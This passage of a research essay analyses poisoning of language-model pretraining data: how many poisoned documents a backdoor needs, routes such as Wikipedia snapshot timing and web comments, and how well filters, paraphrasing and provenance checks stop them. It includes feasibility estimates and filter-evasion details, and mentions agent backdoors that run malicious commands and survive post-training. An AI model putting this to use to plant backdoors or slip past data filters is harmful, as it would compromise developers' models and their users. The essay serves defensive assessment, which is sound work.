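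For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the most likely number therefore seems to be between a few hundred and about 2,000 documents. The fixed-share figure of 14,400 is less likely because dilution would have to become much stronger beyond the tested range, but the evidence does not rule it out.

The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model could help narrow this down. It is the same size as one of the models in the gibberish experiment but was trained on 157 times as much text, and its developers have released the training data and 70 checkpoints. Researchers could train early and late checkpoints on poisoned data and compare how many poisoned documents it takes to compromise each, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia. This would show whether trillions of earlier clean tokens make a model harder to poison, though it would not reproduce the effect of spreading a few hundred poisoned documents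 across 22 trillion tokens.

### Getting text into the corpus

Most early poisoning research assumed that the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could. Some image datasets are lists of captions and web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each of which has hundreds of millions of captioned images.

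Language-model developers use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and an attacker could predict when each article would be added to a snapshot. A malicious edit made just before then could stay in the snapshot even if an editor soon removed it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. At that success rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits, though Wikipedia might well block the attacker first. The team made no malicious edits. They also searched two image datasets for signs of an attack through expired domains and found none.

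Wikipedia is a small and closely watched part of the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They inserted comments into stored copies of pages from Common Crawl and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

| Stage | Share that passes |
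|---|---|
| Page contains comments | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. The other exponents in the extrapolation to 15 trillion tokens would raise the number of pages to 290,000, 1.5 million or 11 million. Graf and colleagues consider 100,000 to a million pages feasible with automated commenting.

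The true effort could be much lower or much higher. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need only about 6,300 successful posts. However, in a separate count of pages with comment systems, only 23% accepted posts without an account, and the simulation could not measure how many posts a site's spam protection would block.

A more serious problem is that the inserted comments were short. They averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain 3% as much poisoned text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Matching those documents would take about 8,400 comments that survived every stage. Nobody seems to have shown that 250 comments this short can plant a backdoor during pretraining.

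Advertising does not work as a route for poisoning. Graf and colleagues also checked more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no advertising text in any of them, because browsers load the advertisements separately.

Deliberately misleading text has already entered web archives. Some opponents of AI run tarpits, which feed crawlers endless generated pages, or tools that serve plausible text and code with deliberate errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) found 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset. Although 564 is more than 250, these documents were not designed to link a trigger to a behaviour, so they are not evidence of a backdoor. They do show that unwanted text can enter a web archive in quantities that would matter if an attacker had written it.

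### What filters leave behind

If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, a filter stops it only by letting fewer than that number through. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents. An attacker who plants 1,000 gets 100 through, which is too few for the gibberish backdoor at the scales tested, but one who plants 10,000 gets 1,000 through, which is more than enough. With this filter in place, the attacker has to plant ten times as many documents, whatever the size of the corpus.

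A developer filtering out poisoned documents can tolerate many false alarms. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 15 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens, so 250 poisoned documents would be one in 60 million. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would flag 15 million of them. That is too many for people to review, but the developer could discard them all and lose only 0.1% of the data.

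A filter can help even if it can't recognise poison. In Graf's simulation, the Dolma 3 filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of the same kind of page with its original comments. The poisoned share of the remaining pages therefore changed little, but the number of poisoned pages fell 18-fold. This reduction helps protect against an attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned pages, provided the developer doesn't crawl more pages to replace those removed. Using an AI model to rewrite the comments in response to the filters' decisions did not significantly increase their chance of passing the filters.

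Removing duplicate documents had no effect in the simulation, presumably because the pages around the comments differed.

Other filters mostly check form. In the experiments by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 66.5% of the code samples from a poisoning service contained invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filtering pipeline for code, compared with 95.0% of real code. For tarpit text, a trivial change in punctuation raised the survival rate from 16.4% to 91.9%. DeepSeek filters out templated and automatically generated web pages, which might stop a crude campaign. But the more effective poison in the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues was ordinary prose in many styles.

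Filters designed to find poison have had mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several on 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean fine-tuning examples, and most configurations caught none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means that a filter finds every poisoned example without a false alarm. Because each filter was set to flag about 100 examples, the best one must have missed roughly 60 of the poisoned ones. *TraceGuard* (2026) had more success with pairs of images and text, suppressing varied attacks in 19 configurations without knowing how much of the data was poisoned. However, it also removed some examples from clean datasets, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem.

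Rewriting web text with a language model, a common way to make synthetic data, works very well against some poisons. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase documents that contained four kinds of poison.

| Poison | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the prompt after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 70.0% for the answer, 6.7% for the trigger |
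| Claim that one company's products are better than another's | 65.3% |

If a developer trained only on paraphrased text, an attacker would need about 21,000 documents for the gibberish to survive in 250 of them. Developers often keep the original text as well, which would weaken this protection. A false claim in fluent prose usually survives paraphrasing, and paraphrasing the same page several times might multiply it.

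Checks on where data came from are more reliable but cover less of it. To protect image datasets, Carlini and colleagues proposed storing a digital fingerprint of every file and rejecting files that had changed. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints, so the check would also have rejected many images with harmless changes. For Wikipedia, they estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes before finalising a snapshot would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. An attacker would then need five times as many attempts to get the same number of edits into the snapshot.

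Neither method works for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages that allow anonymous posts, and looking for new comments between crawls. They have not tested these defences, which would also do little against an attacker who publishes poison as the main text of a website.

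Further training on clean data removes some of the effect of poison that gets through, though it weakened the backdoors in Souly's experiments only slowly and unevenly. Graf's team trained models to favour one company over another without a trigger. At a poison share of 0.1%, the preference rose by 18.6 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters and by 19.0 in one with 1.3 billion. After fine-tuning on clean data, 7.4 and 2.6 points of those increases remained. The scores for each pair of companies came from only 20 comparisons, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the effect clearly faded more in the larger models.

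### Reasons for alarm and for doubt

The agent experiments are the strongest reason for alarm, because the malicious-command backdoor worked far more often in larger models and survived clean post-training. Today's largest models have hundreds of times as many parameters as the largest one that Hu and colleagues tested. If the trend continues, behaviours that failed with a few thousand documents in small models might become feasible in large ones. An estimate based on attacks that make models output gibberish would not account for this change, which is the most dangerous one.

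A single campaign could also affect many developers. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb. Models for less widely spoken languages may be more exposed, because an attacker has less text to compete with and the models often rely more on Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison a median of 8.2% of articles across the other language editions they studied, and up to 25.3% in one.

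There are also specific reasons for doubt. The main agent experiment used about 500,000 short poisoned documents. At the 0.13% success rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place that many through comments. The preferences in Graf's experiment also faded, which is evidence against the idea that larger models always retain poison better. Those preferences had no trigger, though, which makes them easier for clean training to correct. Still, no published experiment has tested whether a backdoor survives anything close to the two trillion tokens of later training in K2-Horizon.

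The easiest kinds of poison to plant are not the most harmful. Gibberish needs few documents, but paraphrasing destroys it, and it is mainly useful for disrupting a service. False claims survive filters and paraphrasing, but they compete with clean text on the same subject, so their share of the text on that subject probably matters. A malicious-command backdoor could do the most damage, and the amount of poison it needs is the least certain. In the 4-billion-parameter model, about 500,000 documents made the easier trigger work on most prompts, while 250 had no effect. Hu and colleagues found that the harder trigger still worked on about 1% of prompts at a poison share of 0.0005%, or roughly 2,500 documents.
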